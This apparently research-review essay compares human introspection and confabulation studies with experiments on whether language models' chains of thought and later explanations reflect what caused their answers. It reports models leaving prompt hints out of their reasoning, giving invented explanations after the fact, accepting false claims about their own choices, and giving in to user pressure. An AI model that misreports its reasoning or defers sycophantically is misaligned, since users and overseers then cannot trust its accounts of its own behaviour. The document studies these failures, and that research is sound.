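Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's experiments asked people about effects that only the experimenters could see. Each person in the stockings survey made one choice, and a preference for the right-hand side shows up only when many people's choices are counted. A person who fails to report such an effect may still know a good deal about their own thinking. Smith and Miller argued that researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes rather than assume they never do.

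Nearly five decades later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this person by person. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A simple model of these choices gives each home a value:

*V* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

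Each *a* is the home's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight of that attribute, meaning how much it matters to the person. The researchers found the weights that best predicted each person's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as considering only one attribute, and compared them with the weights the person reported.

The table shows the average correlation between the two sets of weights, where 1 is a perfect match. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made an accurate report easy, so one column excludes them. The last column shows how much worse other people were at guessing someone's weights after seeing all of that person's choices, with a bonus for guessing correctly.

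| Choice | All participants | Without those who used one attribute | Outside observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 lower |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 lower |

If people worked out their reasons as an outsider would, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, observers who had seen all the same choices should have done just as well, but they did worse. People seem to have some knowledge of their own choices that outsiders lack, and Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely source. The result surprised specialists. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

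People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than guessing, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained much of the difference.

Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different kinds of cause. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were listed on the screen and that anyone would accept as reasons, and they had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson studied an influence that nobody would accept as a reason. A tenant might know exactly how much she cared about traffic and never notice that she favours whichever home is on the right. The accuracy claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds in many cases where people wouldn't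 think to mention the cause. Neither experiment involved moral questions, so it remains open whether moral verdicts are more like the choices between homes or the choices between stockings.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

The classic human experiments are comparable only to the explanations that a model gives after its answer. They would be more informative about chains of thought if participants had talked through their thinking while they chose. Many AI systems remove the chain of thought from the conversation once the model has answered, so a model explaining an earlier answer may be unable to see the text that led to it.

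A model's chain of thought and its later explanation can give different kinds of moral reasons. An analysis of more than 600 trolley problems, where saving some people means sacrificing others, found a shift from duties in the chain of thought to consequences in the later explanation, which MINT Research interprets as rationalization. A reader who saw only the explanation would be misled about what the model had written before answering. But the shift doesn't show which text, if either, gives the real cause of the verdict. A model might discuss duties at length in its chain of thought while its answer depends on the number of lives saved, in which case the later explanation would be more accurate.

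Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a model's explanation of how it added two numbers with its internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model probably learned to explain addition from human texts and separately learned a way of adding that suits its own network.

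This is one of the clearest examples of a model giving a false explanation, but it applies only to explanations given after the answer. If the model had written out the school method first, it could have used the written digits to compute the next ones, and the same explanation might then have been accurate.

The evidence for the internal computation is also limited because the Anthropic researchers traced it through a replacement model, which imitates the original but has parts that people can interpret more easily. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the result applies to the original only as far as the replacement is faithful to it. Changing the original model's activations provides a further check. In another example from the same research, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers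 replaced the activations representing Texas with ones representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

A model can explain a choice that nothing in its earlier computation had singled out. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Each model's runs then had identical text and activations, so it couldn't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

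He then let the sampling software pick an option and added it to the conversation as the model's choice. The model afterwards favoured that option in about 99% of cases. When he asked for an explanation, it gave reasons for whichever option the software had picked. In a control condition, he put both a choice and a reason for it into the conversation, and the models repeated the correct reason, so they could report a reason when one was available.

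Shkolnikov concludes that such an explanation may be a confabulation, produced after a choice that no reason caused. This goes slightly too far if the model's probabilities differed between options. An explanation might then correctly say what made option 7 likely, but it could not truthfully give a reason why this run ended in 7 and another in 3, because chance decided that. The same applies to borderline requests that a model refuses on some runs and accepts on others. Asked about the partner's phone, a model might refuse on one run and cite the risk of stalking, then help on another and cite the user's fear. Each could be a real consideration, but if both were present in both runs, neither explains why the model refused once and helped once.

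### Choice blindness in models

Wu also tested choice blindness in fifteen models. Each model read 200 pairs of replies to users, picked the better reply in each pair and gave its reasons. The next message named the other reply as the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it at rates from 4.1% to 33.0%.

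The models that accepted a false statement about their preference sometimes reversed their assessments completely. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 preferred Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised A for addressing the user's request directly and criticized B as confusing. The models were more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak.

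Most models did far better than people, but they could compare the false statement with their first answer and reasons, which were still in the conversation. To test how much this helped, Wu ran another version in which the models' first answer contained only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, though the abstract presents the result as a surge in blindness. Acceptance fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every error.

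A model that accepts a false statement such as "so you preferred A" may also have noticed the error and be deferring to the user out of politeness. In a separate condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. People in the human experiments had less reason to defer, because nobody argued with them and they could easily blame a wrong answer on their own misreading.

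The experiment is weak evidence about chains of thought, because Wu removed them from the reasoning models' answers. To copy the card trick used on people more closely, a researcher could edit the model's recorded choice and then ask for its reasons. If the researcher also deleted the original reasoning, the model couldn't detect the swap, because it would compute everything afresh from text that held no trace of the original choice. A person still has a memory of the choice and could in principle use it to notice the swap.

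### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test the accuracy of a chain of thought by adding something to the prompt that influences the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two chat models a few worked examples before each question, in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible steps leading to it. In other tests, the prompt suggested an answer. Across 13 sets of questions, these biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models almost never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

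Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A, or hidden data containing the answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then checked whether it acknowledged using the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

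Models seem more likely to mention a hint when it is harder to use. In August 2025, the research organisation METR reported a similar experiment with hints that were too complicated for models to use without writing out some steps. The chains of thought almost always showed that the model was using the hint. A remark about a professor needs no working out, so it can influence the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

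These results show models leaving out a cause, and they are often cited as proof that models give false reasons. They are weaker evidence for that than invented causes would be. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms may not mention that a colleague suggested it, but the symptoms may still be what convinced her. Similarly, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option A and find a sound argument for it. That argument would be a real cause of the answer, so an explanation without the hint would be incomplete rather than false. An invented reason is more serious because it wasn't a cause at all. For example, the split-brain patient's explanation would still be false if he added the snow, because the chicken shed wasn't why he made his choice.

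Showing that a reason is invented is harder, because the researcher has to show both that the stated reason made no difference and that some other factor did. For the partner's phone, the researcher would change the request to rule out stalking, keep the words "without the partner finding out", and see whether the model still refused. The hint studies mostly show that the hint changed the answer, but don't remove the stated reasons one at a time.

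In some of their cases, the model comes closer to inventing its reasons. When a hint points to a wrong answer and the model argues its way there, the argument must contain a mistake, and the model would often not have made that mistake without the hint. This suggests that the hint led the model to fit its argument to the answer. But a bad argument can still be the immediate cause of the answer, just as a shopper might choose stockings because she wrongly believes they are brighter.

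### Models that report the weights behind their choices

The hint studies test only what a model volunteers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested what models could report when asked about particular influences, using a method similar to the one that Morris, a co-author, had used on people.

Researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about natural light and want low ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models to report how heavily they weighed each attribute. They asked in separate conversations so that the models couldn't infer the weights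 by looking back at their choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out guessing from common sense. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers hadn't taught them. For these decision-makers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

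Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with a figure of about 0.80 for people, but the similarity is only rough. People reached that level without special training, and their figure averages a separate correlation for each person, whereas the models' figure pools all the decision-makers. People also did better than 0.80 in one of the studies of homes and worse in the study of films. Still, the models' reports are far too accurate for everything a model writes about its own reasons to be made up.

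The reports may not come from introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave open the possibility that training a model to make certain choices also trains it to describe them correctly, without it examining its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same doubt about stronger claims. It argues that a test of introspection must at least require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the text given to the model. The model must also represent something about its own internal states, not merely respond to them. A thermostat, for example, responds to its own temperature reading but doesn't represent itself as having one.

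Singh and colleagues applied the requirement of privileged access to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict labels that the researchers had derived from the models' own activations. The experiment used short moral statements, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The models were probably judging the statements, even though their success looked like awareness of their internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well on one set of labels using only the model's initial representations of the words. For another set, they shuffled the labels before deriving the direction in the activations, so that it no longer matched the moral content. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

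Singh and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that Claude models can sometimes detect when a researcher has added a concept to their activations. In some prompts, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often mistook these prompts for interference with their activations. The models couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when the answer options included the prompt as the cause. They may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection.

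This critique affects how far anyone can trust a report about a particular answer, but it doesn't revive the accuracy claim, because a report can be accurate without introspection. Suppose a model has learned that it refuses requests that could help stalkers. It could correctly describe most of its refusals from that general fact alone, but it would give the same explanation when some other feature of the wording caused the refusal.

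Researchers at Anthropic have tried to avoid relying on a model's own account by training copies of it to translate activations into English. One copy describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards close reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description might say that the model believes someone is testing it. Changing the prompt or the activations can confirm that the activation distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks.

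Known weights offer a firmer standard because researchers can estimate them from choices, without interpreting activations. Plunkett and colleagues suggest adapting their method to reasoning models to measure how well a chain of thought matches the factors behind an answer. For moral verdicts, this could mean training a model to give known weights to harm, consent and promises, then checking whether it gives them the same importance in its reasoning before each verdict.

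## The argumentative theory and the audience of reasoning

Research on confabulation shows how easily people produce reasons that played no part in their choices, but it doesn't explain why people can do this. The argumentative theory, the most developed version of the function claim, proposes that people reason mainly for an audience. It is hard to apply to reasoning models because the text they write before answering may have no audience to persuade.

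### What reasoning is for

Experiments often find that reasoning distorts the beliefs and decisions it is supposed to improve. To explain this, Mercier and Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the function of reasoning is to devise arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments other people offer. People depend on what others tell them and would learn very little if they believed nobody, but believing everything would make them easy to exploit. Arguments help because a listener can check them without trusting the speaker.

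In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber also reject the popular picture of a slow, careful system that corrects a fast, intuitive one. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* explains that, on their view, reasoning is itself a kind of intuition about reasons. A person who sees a wet road finds it a good reason to think that it has rained, without knowing how she reached that assessment. Slowing down to reason therefore produces more intuitions, this time about which reasons are good, rather than engaging a more reliable system.

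The theory's predictions follow from what speakers and listeners need. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a man may secretly read his wife's messages. The friend who thinks it's wrong gains nothing by finding arguments for the other side, so she should look mostly for arguments for her own, a tendency called myside bias. She also has little reason to perfect her first argument, because her friend's objections will show her what to improve. Her friend has more reason to be careful when he judges her arguments, since accepting a bad one would leave him with a false belief. Together they find arguments for both sides and check them, but if she reasoned alone, nobody would raise the objections.

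De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) write in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* that this division of labour works only if the group's members disagree and share an interest in the truth. In a group that already agrees, the same bias can make decisions worse.

The best-known evidence about groups comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. According to figures cited in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, about 90% of people working alone fail abstract versions of the puzzle, while 70% to 80% of small groups succeed if at least one member has the right idea.

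### People who rejected their own arguments

Groups might do better just because several people notice more than one does. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested more directly whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for the same problems. Using a form of choice blindness, the researchers included one of the participant's own arguments among these.

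Of the participants who believed their own argument was someone else's, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in the other. They rejected these arguments more often when the answer was invalid than when it was valid, so they weren't just being hostile to a stranger. They could tell good arguments from bad ones but had not fully applied that ability to arguments they saw as their own.

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* pointed out, and the figures exclude them. The researchers therefore saw a little over a quarter of all participants reject their own argument. The excluded participants tended to have done well on the problems, so the effect may be weaker in people who think a problem through the first time.

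In their replies to critics, Mercier and Sperber (2019) also predict that respect for a speaker will affect how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument, but not what they conclude once they have understood it. They cite an experiment that presented equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect how people evaluated them. If both results hold, people are lenient with their own arguments but judge other people's by roughly the same standard, whoever makes them.

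### Where psychologists disagreed

The journal published the 2011 article alongside commentaries by other researchers. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepted much of the evidence, including that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. He allowed that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but held that people then came to use it for reflection and important decisions, much as feathers may have evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly. Other commentators thought reasoning has the structure of a dialogue but serves deliberation, or that it evolved to detect lies.

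Evans's objection is hard to answer with experiments on bias, because they can show that people argue for their own side but not that reasoning now does nothing else for them. Solitary scientists seem to support Evans. Mercier and Sperber devote a chapter of their book to the solitary genius and conclude that scientific reasoning, too, succeeds through exchange with peers. This is a plausible account of how scientists test ideas, but people also reason when they work out a tax return alone, mostly to get the right number.

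The objection matters for models because it distinguishes an ability's origin from its current function. A model has no evolutionary history, but later stages of its training can put an ability learned earlier to a different use.

### One-sided chains of thought

The prediction easiest to look for in a chain of thought is myside bias. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. Wan, Jia and Li first measured the probability that a model gave each option with no reasoning, and treated this as its initial belief. They measured the strength of the belief by entropy:

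*H* = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *p* log *p*

Here *n* is the number of options and *p* is the probability of each one. If the model gives four options 25% each, *H* is 1. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, *H* is about 0.12, which counts as a strong belief.

When Mistral-7B was confident in its initial answer to a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter, focused on that answer, supported it more often, and gave fewer reasons to reject the alternatives. When the model was confident but wrong, the error was mostly in the reasoning, and the final answer followed that reasoning. Reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra questions from 22% to 34% but lowered it on the common-sense questions from 71% to 69%.

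This resembles how a person argues for a first impression, but the evidence is correlational. An unbiased reasoner who knows that Paris is the capital of France would also write little and wouldn't argue against Lyon. To show bias, researchers would have to change the model's initial belief while keeping its knowledge the same, and see whether its choice of arguments also changed. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so the result can't show how reinforcement learning on answers affects one-sidedness.

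### Attachment to an answer of one's own

Trouche and colleagues kept an argument the same and changed who had supposedly written it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, did something similar with a model's answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then told Gemma what another, fictitious model had answered and how often that model was right, and let Gemma answer again. In some versions, they replaced the other model's answer with "xx", so Gemma got no advice. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

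Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible to it and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the earlier text by asking it which of two numbers was even and presenting a wrong answer as its own. Gemma dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still using the question. They then repeated the latitude test, but told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma was then no more likely to keep the answer when it was visible than when it was hidden, changing it 33.2% and 31.3% of the time, respectively.

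This is close to what the argumentative theory would predict for a speaker, who has a position to maintain only if it is her own. But the participants in Trouche's experiment often rejected their own argument when they thought it was someone else's, whereas Gemma only stopped favouring its answer. Gemma had also given no argument for that answer, which was just a single letter.

As a listener, Gemma did much worse than the theory predicts for people. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule. If *c* is its confidence in its first answer and *r* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its new confidence should be:

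*c*′ = (1 − *r*)*c* / [(1 − *r*)*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)]

With *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the ideal reasoner loses some confidence but keeps its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, unless its confidence was above about 0.96. Disagreement from an adviser who is right half the time should change nothing, but Gemma still usually switched when its confidence was below 0.77.

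On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice only 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that Gemma showed no confirmation bias in this test. This doesn't contradict the findings on one-sided reasoning, because the test measured how a model weighs advice, while myside bias in the argumentative theory concerns which arguments someone produces. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. Kim and Flanigan found similar deference on moral questions when they included notes about what experts had chosen.

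OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model among those that could follow the advice, also stuck to its visible answers, though the researchers gave it only 150 questions per condition. This design doesn't test whether a model similarly sticks to a tentative answer halfway through a chain of thought.

### Debates between models

If people reason best when they disagree, models might too. For *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a 2026 master's thesis, Tom Pecher set up debates among four models ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion weights. The models answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each model then criticized the others' answers and revised its own, for four rounds. The group's accuracy rose and the models' scores moved closer together.

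Pecher ran several controls to find out why. When the critics supplied irrelevant information, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones got worse. When each model revised its answers alone, its score stayed almost flat. Debates among four copies of the same small, medium or large model didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This fits the theory's condition that group members must start from different views.

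However, different views weren't enough. Four different small models with little knowledge to share got worse as they debated. In other debates, a majority that agreed on a wrong answer persuaded a model with the right answer to abandon it. On questions about the exact words of a famous quotation, the models didn't address one another's arguments, since arguing can't supply a line that none of them can reproduce correctly. On a few runs, one model convinced the whole group that another participant was a copy of itself, although the record of the debate showed otherwise.

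The evidence that models judge others more strictly than themselves is much weaker. Pecher scored ten of the questions by hand and compared answers given in debate with answers given alone. In the text, Pecher reports 18 more correct answers in debate, but the figures in the table add up to 16, and two of those came from initial answers, given before any debate, which leaves 14 out of 160. The largest model did worse in debate than alone.

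This comparison shows that criticism from others sometimes helps more than looking again at one's own answer. That could happen even if all the models were equally strict but knew different things, so the comparison doesn't measure strictness either. The prompts also told critics to point out errors, so their vigilance came partly from the instructions. A closer replication of the experiment by Trouche and colleagues would give a model one of its own arguments, labelled once as its own and once as another model's, and ask whether the argument is sound.

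Pecher also found that good criticism tended to come before correct answers. From the published proportions, a model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when its critics supported the right option, and 53% when they didn't. But easy questions would produce this pattern without any persuasion, because the critics and the model would all tend to get them right. Moral questions are also harder to score than questions about chewing gum, because researchers have no agreed answer key for whether a debate about refusing a request reached the right conclusion.

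### What convinces another model

According to the argumentative theory, speakers need arguments that persuade listeners. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers to exam questions. Reasoning models' success rate was 21 percentage points higher on average when they sent their chain of thought along with their message.

They replaced the chain of thought with other material to see what made the difference. The substitutes in the third, fourth and fifth rows were as long as the original.

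| Sent with the persuasive message | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The model's own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| One concluding sentence, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced about four fifths of the gain from the real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than the reasoning did. Content still had some effect, since adding another model's chain of thought made the message less persuasive than adding nothing, perhaps because it contradicted the message. But these listeners were much less vigilant than Mercier and Sperber believe people are. A person would probably trust an argument less if it came with three pages of random words.

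The 21 points measure how the text affects another model that reads it. That effect could be accidental, so it is not evidence that chains of thought are for persuading. In a comparison more relevant to function, the same study let the persuading model think first but sent only its finished message. If thinking served to find convincing arguments, the message should have become more convincing. Instead, success fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, though it rose by 1.7 points for a small Hunyuan model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking sometimes introduced conflicting material into the message.

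In these tests, private reasoning helped models resist bad arguments more reliably than it helped them write persuasive ones. When models thought before responding to a persuader, the rate at which they gave up correct answers fell by 3.4 points on average if they saw only the persuader's message, and by 10.4 points if they also saw its chain of thought. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasoning also serves to evaluate arguments, so the result counts only against the claim that reasoning mainly justifies and persuades.

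### A dialogue with one side missing

A model could have learned to argue without needing to persuade anyone. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that people write down their justifications and explanations far more often than the inferences behind them. A mathematician may sense that a proof is wrong before she can say why, but she rarely writes about that moment. Training text written by people therefore contains many reasons but very little of the process that came before them.

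The essay concludes that a conversation between a model and its user has "the outward form of the dialogue" in which reasoning works, but is structured like reasoning alone. When two people disagree, each looks for faults in the other's case. A model trained on human approval tends to argue for whatever its user already believes, so the user hears more reasons for one side and nobody tests them. The essay compares such a model to a sophist, who produces conviction without knowledge.

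The description fits some conversations well. Someone who asks for help justifying a decision may receive a polished version of her own argument, and Gemma's readiness to abandon its answers suggests that even a model that disagreed at first might soon give in. De Jong and colleagues also think models make poor challengers in a discussion, because they have no real goals, beliefs or social stakes, and suggest using them to help people prepare for discussions with one another. They report no experiment testing this proposal, though, and Pecher's debates show that models can produce useful criticism when prompted to.

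The essay's claim is too strong as a general account of models. A model that refuses to explain how to read a partner's phone is not arguing the user's side, and the user may well argue back. The essay presents this part as interpretive conjecture. Its direct observations of assistants agreeing too readily include a few of the first author's own conversations, which is limited evidence. Two of its four authors also work for the company that sells the memory system it recommends as part of the remedy.

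The claim also concerns a model's replies to its user, which differ from its chain of thought in their audience. Human raters read replies during training and reward the ones they like, which could make replies more persuasive. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, and users may never see the chain of thought. If a chain of thought sounds like a lawyer's brief, the model may have picked up the style from human writing, even though nobody rewarded the chain for convincing a reader.

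### Telling a habit from a function

Persuasion is a function of a chain of thought if training rewarded the model for convincing someone. It is an inherited habit if the model writes persuasively because the people it learned from did. Someone who had learned English only from courtroom speeches might likewise argue for every item on a shopping list out of habit, though the list would still be for shopping. The same paragraph about stalkers and frightened partners could come from either source, so researchers have to look at how the model came to write it.

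The clearest test would start with a model trained only to predict text. Researchers would measure how one-sided its reasoning is, for instance by counting arguments for and against its initial answer. They would then train two copies on the same questions, rewarding one for correct final answers and the other for convincing a judge who reads its reasoning. If one-sidedness was already high and stayed level or fell in the first copy, it was a habit learned from predicting text. If it grew in the second copy, training had made it serve to persuade. An increase in the first copy wouldn't show that it served to persuade, since stating one case and stopping may be an efficient way to reach an answer.

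An easier test is to change the audience. Researchers could tell a model that nobody will read its reasoning, or that the reader strongly opposes refusals, and see whether it gives different arguments for the same verdict. Writing that serves to persuade should adapt to its reader. But people adapt to their readers too, and a model could have learned this from them. A change in arguments would therefore show that the model can write for an audience, but not that training rewarded it for doing so in its chain of thought. Arguments that stayed the same for every reader would be better evidence of habit, as long as the model did adjust its arguments when asked to write a persuasive reply.

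## How written reasoning affects the verdict that follows

A chain of thought can affect a verdict whatever its purpose. A one-sided argument may still push a model towards refusing, and a careful discussion of both sides may change nothing. The dependence claim is that the verdict would have been the same without the reasons. Researchers can test this by removing a model's written reasoning. Replacing it with different reasoning is a separate test and gives very different results.

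### Why influence is possible but not guaranteed

By the time a reasoning model gives its verdict *v*, its input consists of the user's request *x* and the reasoning *r* that it has just written. Its overall probability of giving that verdict is an average over everything it might have written:

*P*(*v* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*v* | *x*, *r*)

The sum runs over all possible chains of thought. The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular chain in response to the request, and the second is the probability that it gives the verdict *v* after that chain. If the chain had no influence on the verdict, the second factor would be the same for every chain.

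A language model could write out reasoning that has little effect on its verdict. To compute each new token, the model gives weights to the earlier tokens, and it could give its reasoning almost no weight and base the verdict directly on the request. The reasoning can influence the verdict because it is part of the input, but it won't necessarily do so.

Written reasoning could also help regardless of its content, because each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman demonstrated this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small models to write a row of dots before answering, and the models then solved a puzzle about finding three numbers with a given sum, which they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. The models needed special training to use the dots, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning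 helps in this way. Still, a fair test of whether the content of reasoning matters should compare it with other text of the same length.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried several such tests on a large chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, and replaced the text with dots, which didn't improve accuracy. The model's dependence on its reasoning varied greatly by task. Reasoning changed more than 60% of its answers to algebra word problems but less than 10% on three sets of mostly easier science questions. The model is now very old, but these results are still a reason not to assume that a model that depends on its reasoning about algebra also depends on its reasoning about morality.

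### Replacing a model's reasoning with an expert's

The largest known effects on moral choices come from replacing the whole chain of thought. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is mainly a set of 1,000 moral scenarios for grading how well models reason, but it also reports a small experiment on 30 of them. Each scenario offered two actions, and experts wrote an argument of about 500 words for each. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and had the model answer again.

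| Model | Choices that changed after an argument for the other action | Choices that changed after an argument for the same action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

The paper's text names an open Qwen model where its table lists GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear which model produced the middle row. The last column is a control, which shows that the models rarely changed their choices just because a person had written the reasoning.

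*MOREBENCH* concludes that chains of thought are probably faithful in these moral scenarios, but its experiment doesn't show this. It measured how the models respond to someone else's reasoning, and a model could be easily influenced by that reasoning even if the reasoning it writes itself doesn't explain its verdicts.

The models may not have responded to the arguments either. Someone who argues for an action usually says which action is right, and a model could copy that conclusion into its answer without weighing the argument. This is a serious possibility because Zhao and colleagues found that one concluding sentence, repeated many times, persuaded other models better than real reasoning did. The researchers could test this by inserting only the conclusion, or the argument with its conclusion removed.

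The scenarios were also designed to be close calls. When the researchers graded the experts' arguments, the two sides scored almost equally well. A model's verdict might be much harder to change if a user had openly said they wanted to stalk their partner.

### How an early leaning can work through the text

Probes can often predict a model's verdict before the reasoning starts, even though a new argument can reverse more than 80% of a model's choices. An invented example shows how both can be true of the same model.

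Suppose a model receives many requests like the one about the partner's phone. When the user's message ends, the model leans towards refusing 80% of them. Its reasoning supports refusal in 95% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. The last column gives the probability that it finally refuses.

| Early leaning | What the reasoning supports | Share of requests | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
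| Refuse | Refusing | 76% | 0.99 |
| Refuse | Complying | 4% | 0.30 |
| Comply | Refusing | 2% | 0.80 |
| Comply | Complying | 18% | 0.02 |

A researcher who could read the leaning perfectly would use it to predict the outcome. The prediction is right when the model leans towards refusing and refuses, or leans towards complying and complies:

0.76 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94

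The leaning predicts the verdict about 94% of the time, but the written reasoning still has a very strong influence on this model. If the researcher replaces every chain of thought with one that argues for complying, the model refuses 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 24% of requests. If every replacement argues for refusing, it refuses 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 ≈ 95%. A researcher who saw only the 94% figure might wrongly conclude that the model had decided before it wrote its reasoning.

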